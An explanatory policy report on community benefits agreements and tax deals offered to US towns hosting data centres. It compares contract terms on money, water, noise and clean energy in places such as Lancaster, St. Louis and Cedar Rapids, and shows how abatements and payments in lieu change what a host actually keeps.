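# Community benefits agreements and compensation for data centre hosts: can payments rebuild trust where few permanent jobs follow?

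## What does a data centre bring to its host, and why are developers offering payments?

A data centre is a building that houses and runs large computer systems. Email, online banking, video streaming and artificial intelligence (AI) depend on data centres, and the AI boom has led companies to build more and much larger ones. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organisation, found estimates of the number in the United States ranging from 1,500 to nearly 5,000. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that their share will reach 11.8 per cent in 2030.

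In this report, a data centre's host is the town, city or county where it stands, including the residents, the local government, and the school and service districts. Developers now offer hosts cash, funds and public buildings. Some offers are made through a community benefits agreement (CBA), a contract in which the developer promises stated benefits or protections to a municipality or a coalition of residents. Hosts have often given something in return, usually a tax abatement, which reduces or cancels the tax on a project for a set number of years. Whether that is a good trade depends first on what the data centre itself brings to the host.

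### Many builders, few staff

Two business models matter most to a host. A hyperscale data centre is a very large facility that runs the computing of a single cloud or AI company, such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which may own or lease the building. The owner of a colocation data centre leases space to many tenants, often twenty or more, who bring their own computers and rely on the owner for power, cooling and security, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study for Virginia's legislature by its audit and review commission. The tenants may have no other presence nearby, and local officials may never meet them. *Not all data centers are created equal*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that permanent staffing depends heavily on the business model, and that colocation operators are the ones that typically need people on site.

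Construction needs many workers under either model. Crews clear and level the site, put up a steel frame and concrete walls, then install generators, industrial cooling, and miles of cable and pipe. A single building takes about 12 to 18 months, and company representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the peak. A campus of several buildings can take five years or more.

Most of the workers leave once construction ends. A typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 in some distribution centres. Few are needed because the computers run unattended, and staff only replace parts, maintain the electrical and cooling systems and guard the site. In Virginia, 68 per cent of data centre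 investment went on computing and mechanical equipment, most of it from suppliers outside the state, and only about 20 per cent went on construction. A company can therefore honestly announce a billion-dollar project even though very little of that money passes through the host's economy.

AI has widened the range of possible hosts. A bank's computers need to be close to its customers because distance delays the data. Training an AI model can tolerate that delay, so a company can do it wherever it finds power and flat land. The largest campuses need more than 1,000 megawatts, while a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about ten.

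### What the host gains and what it puts up with

Tax revenue is usually the largest local gain from a data centre. Real property tax applies to land and buildings, and personal property tax, where the state allows it, applies to movable equipment such as servers. Buying that equipment can also incur sales tax, but most of that money normally goes to the state. Because servers are expensive and companies replace them about every five years, the personal property tax rate can determine how much a host collects. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring one Virginia county $10.8 million over five years and another only $0.4 million.

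Data centres supplied 31 per cent of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Northern Virginia, in the 2023 fiscal year. Loudoun is a poor guide for most places because it has about half of Virginia's data centre industry. In neighbouring Prince William County, which also has a mature market, the share was 7 per cent. Data centres' small workforces disappoint residents who hoped for jobs, but local officials told JLARC that having few workers is a fiscal advantage because it puts little load on roads and schools.

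Data centre jobs pay well, averaging about $100,000 a year in Virginia for employees and contractors, but there are few of them once construction ends. Meta's $1 billion data centre in Kansas City had around 1,500 construction jobs and 100 operating jobs, according to Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026).

Of the costs, electricity bills have caused the widest anger. In PJM, the power grid that serves 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, existing and forecast data centre demand accounted for 9 per cent of the wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to the grid's independent market monitor (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure counts only payments that keep enough power plants available, not any effect on the price of the energy itself. It is also much smaller than the total increase in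 the region's wholesale price, which was 50.3 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), attributed only part of the rise in availability payments to data centres.

Water use varies widely between data centres. Meta's planned data centre in El Paso, Texas, is due to use an average of 750,000 gallons a day at first, according to Brookings. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from GMU CARE at George Mason University, reports that about 83 per cent of the state's data centres use no more water than a large office building. The cooling system explains much of the difference. Evaporative cooling consumes water, while dry cooling can avoid on-site water use but needs more electricity, so a developer who promises to save water may be adding to the demand for power.

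Noise is the most local of the complaints. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, report measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used 55 decibels outdoors, averaged over day and night, as the level at which noise starts to annoy people, so the upper end of that range is a nuisance but not a danger to hearing. Neighbours describe a constant low hum. A host that wants quiet would need more than local noise ordinances. JLARC found that the hum rarely breaks these ordinances, which councils wrote with parties and barking dogs in mind, and that the top civil penalty in Virginia was $500.

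Land is the remaining complaint, and the campuses are large. Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers about 1,200 acres that used to be farmland.

These benefits and harms fall on different people. Tax revenue goes into a common budget, the hum reaches the nearest streets, and higher power prices spread across a whole region. A fund for one township can pay the neighbours something, but it does nothing for a household two states away whose power bill has risen.

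### Who controls what

The developer secures the land, applies for permits and negotiates with local officials. The end user, the company whose computers will fill the building, may not appear publicly until late in the process. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that NorthPoint Development has offered every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 if it is allowed to build a data centre for Amazon. NorthPoint can promise a cheque or a sound wall, but the end user largely decides how many people work in the finished building. If the end user has signed nothing, the host may be unable to hold anyone to a jobs figure.

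The council or county board decides on zoning and permits, and usually on local tax relief. Its power is greatest early on, because a permit gives the developer rights under the rules in force on the day of issue. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports that when Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centres in March 2026, two projects already in permitting continued under the old rules. School districts are in a weaker position because they commonly depend on property tax, but in many places another body grants the abatements that reduce it.

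A town cannot bargain for what its state controls, above all electricity rates. The electric utility supplies the power and builds the lines, but a state commission approves its rates and how it divides the cost among customers. In November 2025, Virginia's commission created a separate rate class for the largest users, with minimum payments and 14-year contracts. States also write the sales tax exemptions for data centres, which nearly 40 now offer, and a state legislature can take siting decisions away from a council.

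Residents control none of this directly. They can speak at hearings, organise, sue and vote, but only if they know about the project in time, and often they have not. Greg LeRoy, who directs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, cites an academic's finding that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. LeRoy (2026) argues in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* that states should ban such agreements and require 90 days' public notice, with the end user's legal name in the application.

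### Why the offers came

At the end of 2024 the usual question was how to attract data centres. Several Virginia counties had cut their tax rates on computer equipment to win projects, and JLARC recommended that the state make data centre sites eligible for development grants, partly so that poorer areas could compete. By October 2026, Miklian counted 603 moratoria and other restrictions adopted by local governments across the country, 534 of them that year. In November voters chose the restrictive side on all 42 local ballot questions about data centres that Miklian identified. In Washington Post–Schar School polling cited by GMU CARE, the share of people comfortable with a new data centre in their community fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2026.

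This change weakened the companies' main bargaining tool, the threat to build somewhere else. Officials who want the tax base fear losing a project, but residents who expect little from it would be glad to see it go. Miklian argues that the threat therefore loses much of its force. Delay had also become expensive. *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that local opposition stalled $130 billion of US projects in three months.

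The offers are modest next to that sum. Levy and Huamani (2026), in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*, reported for the Associated Press that Meta and Amazon have each said they will spend $1 billion on host communities in the coming years, and that Google expects its local programmes to reach the same total by the end of 2027. Together with Microsoft, these companies plan more than $600 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, an average of about $150 billion each. A billion dollars spread over several years is less than one per cent of that average.

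Some of the new promises concern tax. Microsoft has pointed to a couple of local tax breaks it will forgo. Google has said it will pay full real property taxes on the buildings and land of all its new campuses. This is a real concession that a county assessor could check, but it leaves open what Google will pay on the servers inside, which are personal property and may be worth more than the building.

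### Mitigation, compensation, acceptance and trust

Arguments about these offers often confuse mitigation, compensation, acceptance and trust. Mitigation reduces a harm, for example by building a wall around the generators, using slower fans or recycling cooling water. Compensation pays for a harm that remains. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a better recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, near a very large data centre now under construction. The new pool may benefit residents, but it will not reduce the data centre's noise. Acceptance is a decision to let the project go ahead, whether by permit, by vote or by not objecting. Trust is an attitude towards the people who made the promises, including local officials.

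A council short of money may accept a project from a company it does not trust, while a resident who believes what the company says may still not want the farmland built over.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman set out the standard definition of trust in organisational research. They define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, even without the means to monitor or control it. They name three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, which for a data centre company might mean keeping noise at the nearest house under a stated limit. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster beyond the wish for profit. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable, and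 a host would look for it in honest disclosure and in promises kept after the permits are issued.

A community benefits agreement that lets the host measure everything and collect a penalty for every breach makes the host less vulnerable. By this definition, then, signing one does not show trust and may show distrust. Trust could still grow if the company kept to the agreement for years and anyone could check that it had.

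A permit or a favourable vote is evidence of acceptance but only weak evidence of trust. A better test would be to survey the same residents before the offer and again some years into operation, asking whether they think the company is competent, well-intentioned and honest, and separately whether they want the data centre. Attitudes can change for reasons other than the payment, so a similar town that received no money should be surveyed for comparison. If a host that was free to refuse an expansion agreed to it with lighter guarantees than it had demanded the first time, that would be hard to explain without some trust. The polling figure that fell from 69 to 35 per cent measured comfort with having a data centre nearby, which is closer to acceptance, and it does not show how much of the fall comes from distrust of the companies.

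On this account, how companies handle secrecy affects trust at least as directly as how much they pay. Amazon, Google and Microsoft say they have stopped requiring officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Meta says it is reviewing its use of them. Kathryn Hoffman, whose environmental group has sued over two prospective Google data centres in Minnesota, told Levy and Huamani that she sees more public relations from Google but no more disclosure of critical details. Water utilities and environmental advocates interviewed for *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, similarly complained that there is no standard reporting for each facility that would let a community compare actual use with what the developer promised during permitting.

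## What do community benefits agreements for data centres contain?

Many of the gifts developers offer a host community are informal promises. Daniel Metzger, of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Hoplamazian that such promises are not always legally enforceable. A community benefits agreement (CBA) is meant to solve this by putting them in a contract. Community groups in Los Angeles developed this type of agreement in 2001 for a very different kind of project. Enough time has passed to judge the results of that contract, but not those of any data centre agreement.

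### The first agreement

The Staples Center, a sports arena in downtown Los Angeles, opened in 1999. According to Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms*, it was built with little community input, and the results frustrated neighbours and people who worked there. In 2000 the owners announced a second phase of hotels, homes, shops and entertainment, now called L.A. Live. Saito and Truong (2014), in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement*, call it the largest project in contemporary downtown Los Angeles.

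This time the neighbours organised first, forming a coalition that grew to 29 organisations, including two labour unions, and about 300 people who lived near the arena. The coalition could threaten to delay the project with a lawsuit under California's environmental review law. The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), signed a CBA with the coalition. In return, its members agreed to speak in favour of the project at public hearings and to give up certain legal claims.

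AEG had to provide $1 million for parks and recreation and up to $650,000 in interest-free loans for affordable housing. Anyone who built homes in the district had to build or subsidise one affordable home for every five. The job terms were looser. Local hiring was only a goal in the contract, although CP&DR, a California planning newsletter, reported that the developers had promised to hire local residents for most of the permanent jobs. Paying a living wage in 70 per cent of jobs was also a goal, but AEG did have to report on wages each year.

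Marantz (2015), in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, cites an estimate that developers and community groups had signed between 17 and 50 self-described community benefits agreements in the United States by 2008. Cleveland has used such agreements for economic development projects since 2013, according to Brookings.

### Signing with a coalition or with a city

In Los Angeles the coalition's members could take AEG to court themselves, a power they wanted because they did not trust the city to act. A consultant had called the city's enforcement of its living wage law "remarkably passive" in an evaluation, and auditors later found that its redevelopment agency did a poor job of checking that developers delivered what they had promised in return for subsidies.

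In most data centre agreements, by contrast, a city or county signs for the public. The best known is in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the developer Chirisa Technology Parks is building two data centre campuses. City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), a draft from the month the council considered the deal, rules out enforcement by any third party. A resident kept awake by the fans could not sue under the contract and would have to persuade the city to do so.

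Agreements also differ in who controls the money. AEG had to pay for a study of the neighbourhood's needs before its parks money could be spent. In Lancaster, a committee of six decides how to spend half of the developer's contributions. Its members are the city's planning director, a mayoral appointee approved by the council, one representative each from the local economic development company and the community foundation, and two from the developer's side. The city decides how to spend the other half after consulting the developer's companies, which may audit both funds every year.

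A city has advantages over a coalition as a signatory. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* notes that a local government can use its power over zoning and utility connections to win benefits, while a coalition has only its own organisation and money. Public records laws usually cover a city's contract, but a coalition and a developer can keep theirs private.

A coalition may also fail to represent the residents. *Role of Community Benefits Agreements in Equity and Inclusion* (Rosado, 2020) describes the CBA for Atlantic Yards, a large redevelopment in Brooklyn, New York, as the product of political patronage. Some local organisations were left out of the negotiations, others were hand-picked, and one was formed solely to support the agreement. Even the well-regarded Los Angeles coalition had divided interests. The president of the hotel workers' union was wary of delaying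 a project that would bring union jobs, and the deal left out most of the environmental measures the coalition had proposed.

State law may determine who can sign a CBA. Tennessee bars local governments from requiring a CBA as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, according to the World Resources Institute, and Texas prevents them from requiring or enforcing CBAs at all. El Paso's terms with Meta are in an economic development agreement and several companion contracts.

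### Did developers keep earlier promises?

There is little evidence on how often CBAs succeed. A 2011 review by a Tulane Law School institute judged that ten of 18 CBAs had been successfully implemented, according to Samikchhya Bhusal, writing for NOlympics LA, which campaigns against the Olympic Games in Los Angeles. A count like that depends heavily on what the reviewers accept as success. The Los Angeles case shows that success is hard to judge even for a contract that many practitioners treat as a model.

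Marantz checked public records and interviewed 30 people to find out what had happened there. AEG paid the full $1 million it had promised for parks, half towards improving a city park and half towards a new recreation centre, though the centre was finished almost six years late. The payment may not have been extra money, because AEG could ask the city to deduct it from the park fees that any developer would owe, and the coalition had agreed to support that request.

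The contract required AEG to publish a report on wages every year, but AEG did not do so until 2014. That report showed that the project had met the 70 per cent goal by 2013, but not whether it had done so earlier. A non-profit organisation was supposed to report on local hiring, but Marantz could not get those reports from the organisation, the city clerk or AEG, so it is unclear whether the hiring goal was met.

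Under the housing promise, the developers supported the required number of homes, but the contract did not say how much support they had to give. In 2005 the city capped the contribution at $40,000 a home, which coalition members considered too little. Marantz estimates that the developers paid about a tenth of what 366 of the homes cost to build. Of the 377 homes they could claim credit for, 200 were dormitory rooms for young people, although the CBA gave priority to housing for families. A nearby apartment building with no CBA set aside a larger share of its homes for very poor tenants, because the tax credits that helped pay for it required this.

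For data centres too, the details of a vague clause tend to be settled later, when the community has less leverage, and a promise adds little if the law already requires the same thing.

### Ten agreements, and what they cover

Until 2026 almost nobody could compare data centre agreements, because so few were public. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes how the Federation of American Scientists searched for them. The group started with Brookings and Columbia articles that mentioned deals in Cedar Rapids, St. Louis and El Paso, then searched the local press for signs of a contract. Most of the agreements it found were already public but hard to locate, and for some it had to file public records requests. By September 2026 it had collected ten agreements.

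Only Lancaster's agreement was titled "community benefits agreement". The others had names such as "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement", and community benefits were a small part of contracts mainly about land, pipes and taxes. The Federation of American Scientists counts them all as CBAs because they bind a developer to do things for the community. The name is spreading. WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the supervisors of Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre project with a $14 million CBA in September 2026. Middlesex Township's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) is a contract with the owner of a site of about 694 acres.

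The comparison describes all ten as executed, meaning signed and in force, but the researchers had the text of at most seven signed contracts. The St. Louis terms refer to a final CBA still to come. Frederick County, Maryland, had not signed an agreement either. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reported in early September that the developer had applied for one and that the county was taking public comments until 10 September. The county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, rejected the application on 14 September, according to Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). The document listed for Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis of an agreement rather than the agreement itself.

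Eight of the ten documents cover financial contributions, six cover energy, six water and five noise. Three cover lighting and two electronic waste. The payments can be large for a small place. In Festus, Missouri, the developer would pay $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but both payments depend on it receiving a tax abatement. Warrenton's schedule includes $45 million for the county sheriff and $30 million for emergency services over 15 years, but only $100,000 for the school district.

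These counts make the environmental terms look stronger than they are, because a document can mention a subject without committing anyone to much. El Paso's agreement is one of the six that cover water, but it only refers to a separate contract with the water utility. In DeKalb, Illinois, clean energy is optional. Of the five documents that cover noise, two give a limit in decibels. Festus's limit of 60 decibels at the edge of a home's property repeats the city's existing code, and the other limit is in Frederick's rejected agreement. So no signed contract sets a decibel limit stricter than local law.

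Some terms go beyond the usual. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the Festus site can sell to the developer from the first permit until three years after the building is cleared for occupation. A household that cannot bear the noise may benefit more from this option than from a new fire station.

### Lancaster, clause by clause

WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025) reports that Lancaster's agreement went to the city council on 20 November 2025. It runs for 20 years and covers three buildings totalling about 2 million square feet, two on an eastern campus and one on a western campus. Three property companies signed with the city. The first tenant, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is not a party to the agreement.

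The developer's companies owe $20 million, half to an economic development fund at the Lancaster County Community Foundation and half to the city's fund for sustainability and clean energy. For each of the two eastern buildings, the draft requires $5 million when the construction loan first pays out and another $5 million within 30 days of opening. If the second building is never built, half of the money never falls due. The western building has about half of the total floor space but requires no payment to either fund. Brookings puts CoreWeave's commitment to the project at $6 billion, so the two funds together equal about a third of one per cent of that.

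Another payment, of $250,000, is for planning how to use the economic development fund. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) adds this to the $20 million. The draft and the city's own summary both count it as part of the $20 million, so $20 million looks like the right total.

A letter of credit is a bank's written promise to pay a stated sum when it receives the required documents. The developer's companies must provide one for $20 million before construction of the first building begins in earnest, unless the city accepts a guarantee from a company worth at least $100 million. If a payment is late, the city can collect from the bank. *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends letters of credit because they let a host enforce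 payment without an expensive lawsuit. The letter of credit is probably the strongest part of the agreement, although it covers only financial obligations.

**Water.** Each campus may use up to 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day, which Columbia compares to the daily use of about 65 households. The City of Lancaster's summary for residents, *About the Community Benefits Agreement*, puts the previous user's consumption at 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day. A water meter can show whether a campus keeps to the limit. No other signed agreement among the ten has a daily water limit in its own text. The developer must also use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. As Columbia notes, cooling is among the largest uses of energy in a data centre, and the agreement has no efficiency standard for it.

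**Noise.** Noise from either campus must not exceed the pre-construction background level in nearby homes or parks. Columbia and the Federation of American Scientists criticise the draft for not giving a decibel figure, which is only partly fair because the draft explains how to set one. Engineers measure the background noise at the nearest homes, and the level in the quietest hour becomes the limit, with separate limits for day and night. On a quiet street, this could be stricter than an ordinary fixed limit.

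The clause has other weaknesses. A new source exactly as loud as the background raises the total by about three decibels, so a campus could comply with the limit and still be audible. Columbia adds that the limit applies to each campus separately, which would matter for homes within earshot of both. The larger problem is testing, which the developer must do once, when the buildings on a campus are complete. After that, the city can ask for a check only in response to a reasonable complaint, and only once every two years. The summary for residents says that testing will take place before and after the sites open, but leaves out the two-year restriction.

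Still, without the agreement there would have been no noise limit. Reber reported in *Data center noise won’t be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances* that the city's noise ordinance did not cover industrial noise.

The summary and the draft contract differ most on clean energy. Residents read in the summary that all the buildings will use 100 per cent clean electricity. Under the draft, the developer can meet this commitment with renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States. A certificate records that someone generated a unit of renewable power, and a company can buy one while running its building on ordinary grid power. Nuclear power also qualifies as clean. If the tenant certifies before opening that it has a ten-year contract for clean electricity, the developer has met its duty for the whole 20 years.

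The developer can also pay a fee instead of having the contract cover all of the electricity. If the contract covers only 80 per cent, the developer pays $2.5 million for an eastern building or $5 million for the western one. These sums double at 60 per cent. A second letter of credit, for $10 million, secures the payments.

Whether the payments are high enough depends on how much electricity a building uses, which Columbia points out the agreement does not state. Suppose an eastern building draws a steady 100 megawatts. Over ten years, one fifth of its consumption would come to about 1.75 million megawatt-hours. Paying $2.5 million would then be cheaper than buying clean power if it cost even $1.50 more per megawatt-hour, so the payment would work more like a modest fee than a deterrent.

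The missing figure also makes the deal hard to compare with those in other industries. Columbia mentions that the small town of Byron, New York, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280-megawatt solar farm, or about $89,000 per megawatt. Lancaster's agreement doesn't give enough information to calculate its payment per megawatt.

The developer must make "good faith efforts" to hire local people and must write a hiring plan with percentage goals, but the agreement doesn't specify any percentages. It also leaves the details on waste heat, emergencies and electronic waste to later plans, most of which need the city's approval. If an emergency call-out costs the city more than $25,000, the developer pays the excess.

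Columbia criticises the agreement for often using flexible language where it could have set measurable standards. For instance, the developer must "reasonably maximize" its capture of rainwater and design for climate resilience "where feasible". Much of the air quality section requires compliance with laws that apply anyway. The criticism is fair for the hiring, heat and air terms, but less fair for the funds and the water limit, which are as definite as such clauses usually get. The city's summary is broadly accurate, but it lists firm and loose promises together in the same confident language, so a resident could not tell them apart.

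### Two other ways to write the deal

Pima County, Arizona, secured weaker financial commitments. Its memorandum with the developer gives explicit figures in several areas, but only as projections. The developer alone decides whether and how to spend the money, so residents could wait years for it without any breach of the agreement. The physical terms are firmer. The developer must cool the data centre with air and may use water only for domestic purposes such as kitchens and toilets, a restriction that may be worth more than a fund in a desert county.

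In St. Louis the developer would pay $30 per square foot of data centre, almost $16 million in total, and more if the building grows. The money would go to environmental justice, infrastructure and inclusion projects, and Hoplamazian reports that the plans include citywide public Wi-Fi. Lancaster's $20 million comes to about $10 per square foot across all three buildings, a third of the St. Louis rate. Floor space is easy for a city to check, but it is a poor measure of how much power a data centre uses or how much its computers are worth.

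The St. Louis energy promise is weak. According to Columbia Law School, the developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its power from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it only has to "endeavor" to buy local certificates.

| | Lancaster | Pima County | St. Louis (terms not final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million as two buildings progress | Projected sums, at the developer's discretion | $30 per square foot, almost $16 million |
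| Water | 20,000 gallons a day at each campus | Air cooling, with water for domestic use only | Closed-loop cooling, no daily limit |
| Electricity | 100% clean, certificates allowed, payments for a shortfall | Matched with renewable energy certificates | "Reasonable efforts" towards 50% renewable |
| Noise | Background level before construction | No term | Sound barriers and a yearly independent report |

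St. Louis set several of its strictest terms as binding conditions on the land-use permit rather than in the CBA. These include the cooling system, the noise report and a limit on how much energy the building may use beyond what its computers need.

### The case for CBAs and the limits of a contract

Supporters argue that rules for data centres are often missing or out of date, and that a town cannot wait for its state or the federal government to write better ones. The World Resources Institute describes a CBA as a community's main defence where public protections are weak. A CBA can also protect a community if a later government repeals those protections. A contract can deal with one site's problems, such as a street directly behind the generators, and direct money to the people who live closest. Brookings wants CBAs to include figures on jobs, tax revenue and other benefits, and wants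 companies to publish the models behind their revenue forecasts, since developers often overestimate to win support.

Lancaster supports part of this case. The city had no rule on industrial noise, and two large sites now have one. But several of the ten agreements add little to existing law. The World Resources Institute's own Devashree Saha told Hoplamazian that the evidence on whether CBAs improve matters is mixed, especially in smaller towns. She said that communities and developers do not usually negotiate as equals, and that coalitions struggle to hold developers to account.

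The main objection to CBAs is that they cannot replace a zoning ordinance. A CBA covers one project and officials can negotiate it in private, whereas an ordinance applies to every data centre in the area and the public can comment before the council adopts it. In Lancaster, the community group Lancaster Stands Up said it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council voted. Local officials with experience of both told the Federation of American Scientists that a CBA cannot fix a gap in the zoning code, and that an ordinance cannot capture commitments specific to one project. They advised writing the two to reinforce each other. The World Resources Institute agrees, and recommends that local governments put basic protections into law before negotiating for more.

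Lancaster did it in the opposite order. In February 2025 the city's zoning officer advised that data centres were already a permitted use on both sites. The developer bought the land and began work, which left the city little room to refuse. The draft CBA exempted the two campuses from new zoning rules that the city was preparing for data centres, provided that the developer submitted plans for the western campus within two years. So the developer gained protection from future regulation as well as goodwill. DeKalb's agreement similarly exempts the project from most later ordinances. A host that agrees to such an exemption should ensure that the contract is at least as strict as the rules it expects to write.

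In Lancaster's draft, both sides state that the agreement, including the $20 million, has no connection with past or future approvals and is meant to address the city's concerns about the project's effects. They probably included this statement because of anti-bribery laws. According to Hoplamazian, these laws make it difficult for a local government to accept benefits openly in exchange for approving a project, but officials can sign binding agreements for benefits connected to harm the project may cause. Limits on water and noise clearly meet that condition, but a general economic development fund is less closely connected to such harm.

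The council amended its new zoning rules in July 2026 so that both projects could continue (Mahfuz, 2026, *Lancaster City Council votes to pass amendment to regulate data centers*). Any further data centre in Lancaster would have to follow the new rules, but its developer would owe nothing under the CBA. Danene Sorace, who was mayor when the city negotiated the agreement, said Lancaster had no space for another data centre.

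## What is a host left with after tax abatements and payments in lieu?

Lancaster's agreement is unusual because it contains no tax relief. In six of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists collected, the host receives benefits but also gives up some tax. The lost tax can be many times larger than the payments, so a host needs to count both together.

### How each instrument moves money

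Suppose a data centre would owe $100 a year in property tax. A 90 per cent abatement cuts the bill to $10. Under a 90 per cent rebate, the company pays the full $100 and the host sends $90 back. The host ends up with $10 either way, but with a rebate it holds the money first and can keep it if the company fails to meet a condition. Abatements often apply only to new value. In Texas, an abatement can exempt all or part of the increase in a property's value for up to ten years, so the host still collects the tax it already received on the bare land.

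A payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) is a negotiated payment that replaces all or part of a tax. A company that would otherwise owe $100 in tax pays $25 under a 25 per cent PILOT. Developers sometimes list PILOTs among the benefits they bring, although a PILOT is the part of the tax bill they still pay.

A betterment fund is a local fund that the developer pays into, often in exchange for an abatement. Under a test from the Federation of American Scientists, the host breaks even only if the fund receives at least as much as the abatement saves the developer. An abatement that saves $90 a year for ten years would therefore require at least $900. The test assumes that the company would have built the data centre and paid full taxes without the abatement, which may not be true.

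A state sales tax exemption usually covers more than the servers. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025), in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, explain that a data centre company would normally pay sales tax on its building materials, generators, cooling systems and servers, and again whenever it replaced the servers. When a state certifies a data centre as exempt, it typically cancels the local share of the sales tax along with its own. Local governments in Georgia lost $136 million this way in 2025. Wisconsin's revenue department expects the exemption to save the company behind a typical project $8.5 million during construction and $735,000 a year afterwards, according to WPR's *Local leaders see data centers as revenue boon*. Replacing the computers every five years would add about $1.6 million a year to the saving.

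Many cities also collect a tax or franchise fee on electricity sales, which can bring in a lot of money from a customer as large as a data centre. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, gives back 75 per cent of the franchise fee it collects on each data centre's power. DeKalb, Illinois, exempts its data centre from half of the city's electricity tax for 20 years.

### Missouri's Chapter 100 method

Chapter 100 of Missouri's statutes lets a city or county remove equipment from the tax roll by owning it on paper. The usual steps are:

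1. The city issues industrial revenue bonds to pay for the servers. The company or an affiliate usually buys the bonds itself, so the money goes round in a circle.
2. The city takes legal title to the servers, which are then exempt from property tax because they are public property.
3. The city leases the servers back to the company. The rent covers the payments on the bonds, so these two sums also cancel out.
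4. The company pays whatever PILOT it has negotiated.
5. When the bonds end, the company takes the title back and the equipment becomes taxable again.

Warrenton, Missouri, has approved $85 billion in bonds for a data centre, which the Federation of American Scientists works out at about $10 million per resident. The total is a poor measure of the city's risk because it is a ceiling on how much equipment can pass through the arrangement, and a city that issues such bonds doesn't normally have to repay them from its own funds. City of De Soto's *Data Center Campus Project*, a guide for residents of a Kansas city using similar bonds, likewise describes them as a legal vehicle that involves no city debt or credit. The loss Warrenton's residents face is the tax on the servers.

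Tax increment financing, the main local subsidy in Wisconsin, can put public money at risk. A city draws a boundary around the project, typically borrows to pay for roads and pipes inside it, and repays the debt with the new property tax from the project. Beaver Dam plans to borrow about $10 million for public infrastructure and up to $100 million for development costs at a site reportedly meant for Meta. If such a project generates too little tax, local taxpayers may have to cover the debt. Mount Pleasant reduced its risk by having Microsoft guarantee $1.4 billion of property value by the start of 2028. If the value is lower, Microsoft must pay the difference, up to $15 million.

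### Calculating the net gain

For a deal that lasts n years, the host's net gain in today's money is:

Net gain = Σ (Tₜ + Pₜ + Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to n

Here T is the tax the company still pays in year t, P is its PILOTs and B is its other contributions. C is the added public cost, such as road repairs, fire cover and new water lines. The discount rate, r, accounts for a dollar in ten years being worth less than a dollar now.

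This formula compares the deal to having no data centre, which is the right comparison if the company would have gone elsewhere without the tax relief. If it would have come anyway, the host should compare the deal to the same data centre paying full tax, and what looked like a large gain may turn out to be a large loss.

Officials rarely know which is true, but they can calculate how sure they need to be. Suppose a host would keep half of the full tax under a deal, counting PILOTs and contributions. If it refuses the deal, it gets either all of the tax or none of it. On average, then, the deal pays only if the chance that the company would have come anyway is less than half. For a host that keeps a tenth of the tax, that chance must be less than one in ten. (This ignores public costs and any other use of the land.)

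### Cedar Rapids

Cedar Rapids will rebate 70 per cent of a data centre project's property tax for 20 years. The project could generate up to $1 billion in property tax, and the rebate is estimated at $529 million after limits in the contract. The developer will pay a total of $18 million into a betterment fund, about 3.4 per cent of the rebate. NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* (2026), a guide from New Jersey's economic development agency, identifies the developer as QTS. Under a separate deal with the city, Google pays $350,000 to $400,000 a year for each building and also receives a tax exemption of about 70 per cent.

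If the data centre generates the full $1 billion in tax, the host keeps about $471 million and receives $18 million through the betterment fund, a total of $489 million before public costs and discounting. That is a large gain compared with an empty site, but $511 million less than the same data centre would have paid without the rebate. The deal was worth offering if the chance that QTS would have come anyway was below 49 per cent. Without the fund, the threshold would have been 47 per cent, so the part of the deal residents are most likely to hear about makes almost no difference to whether it was worth offering.

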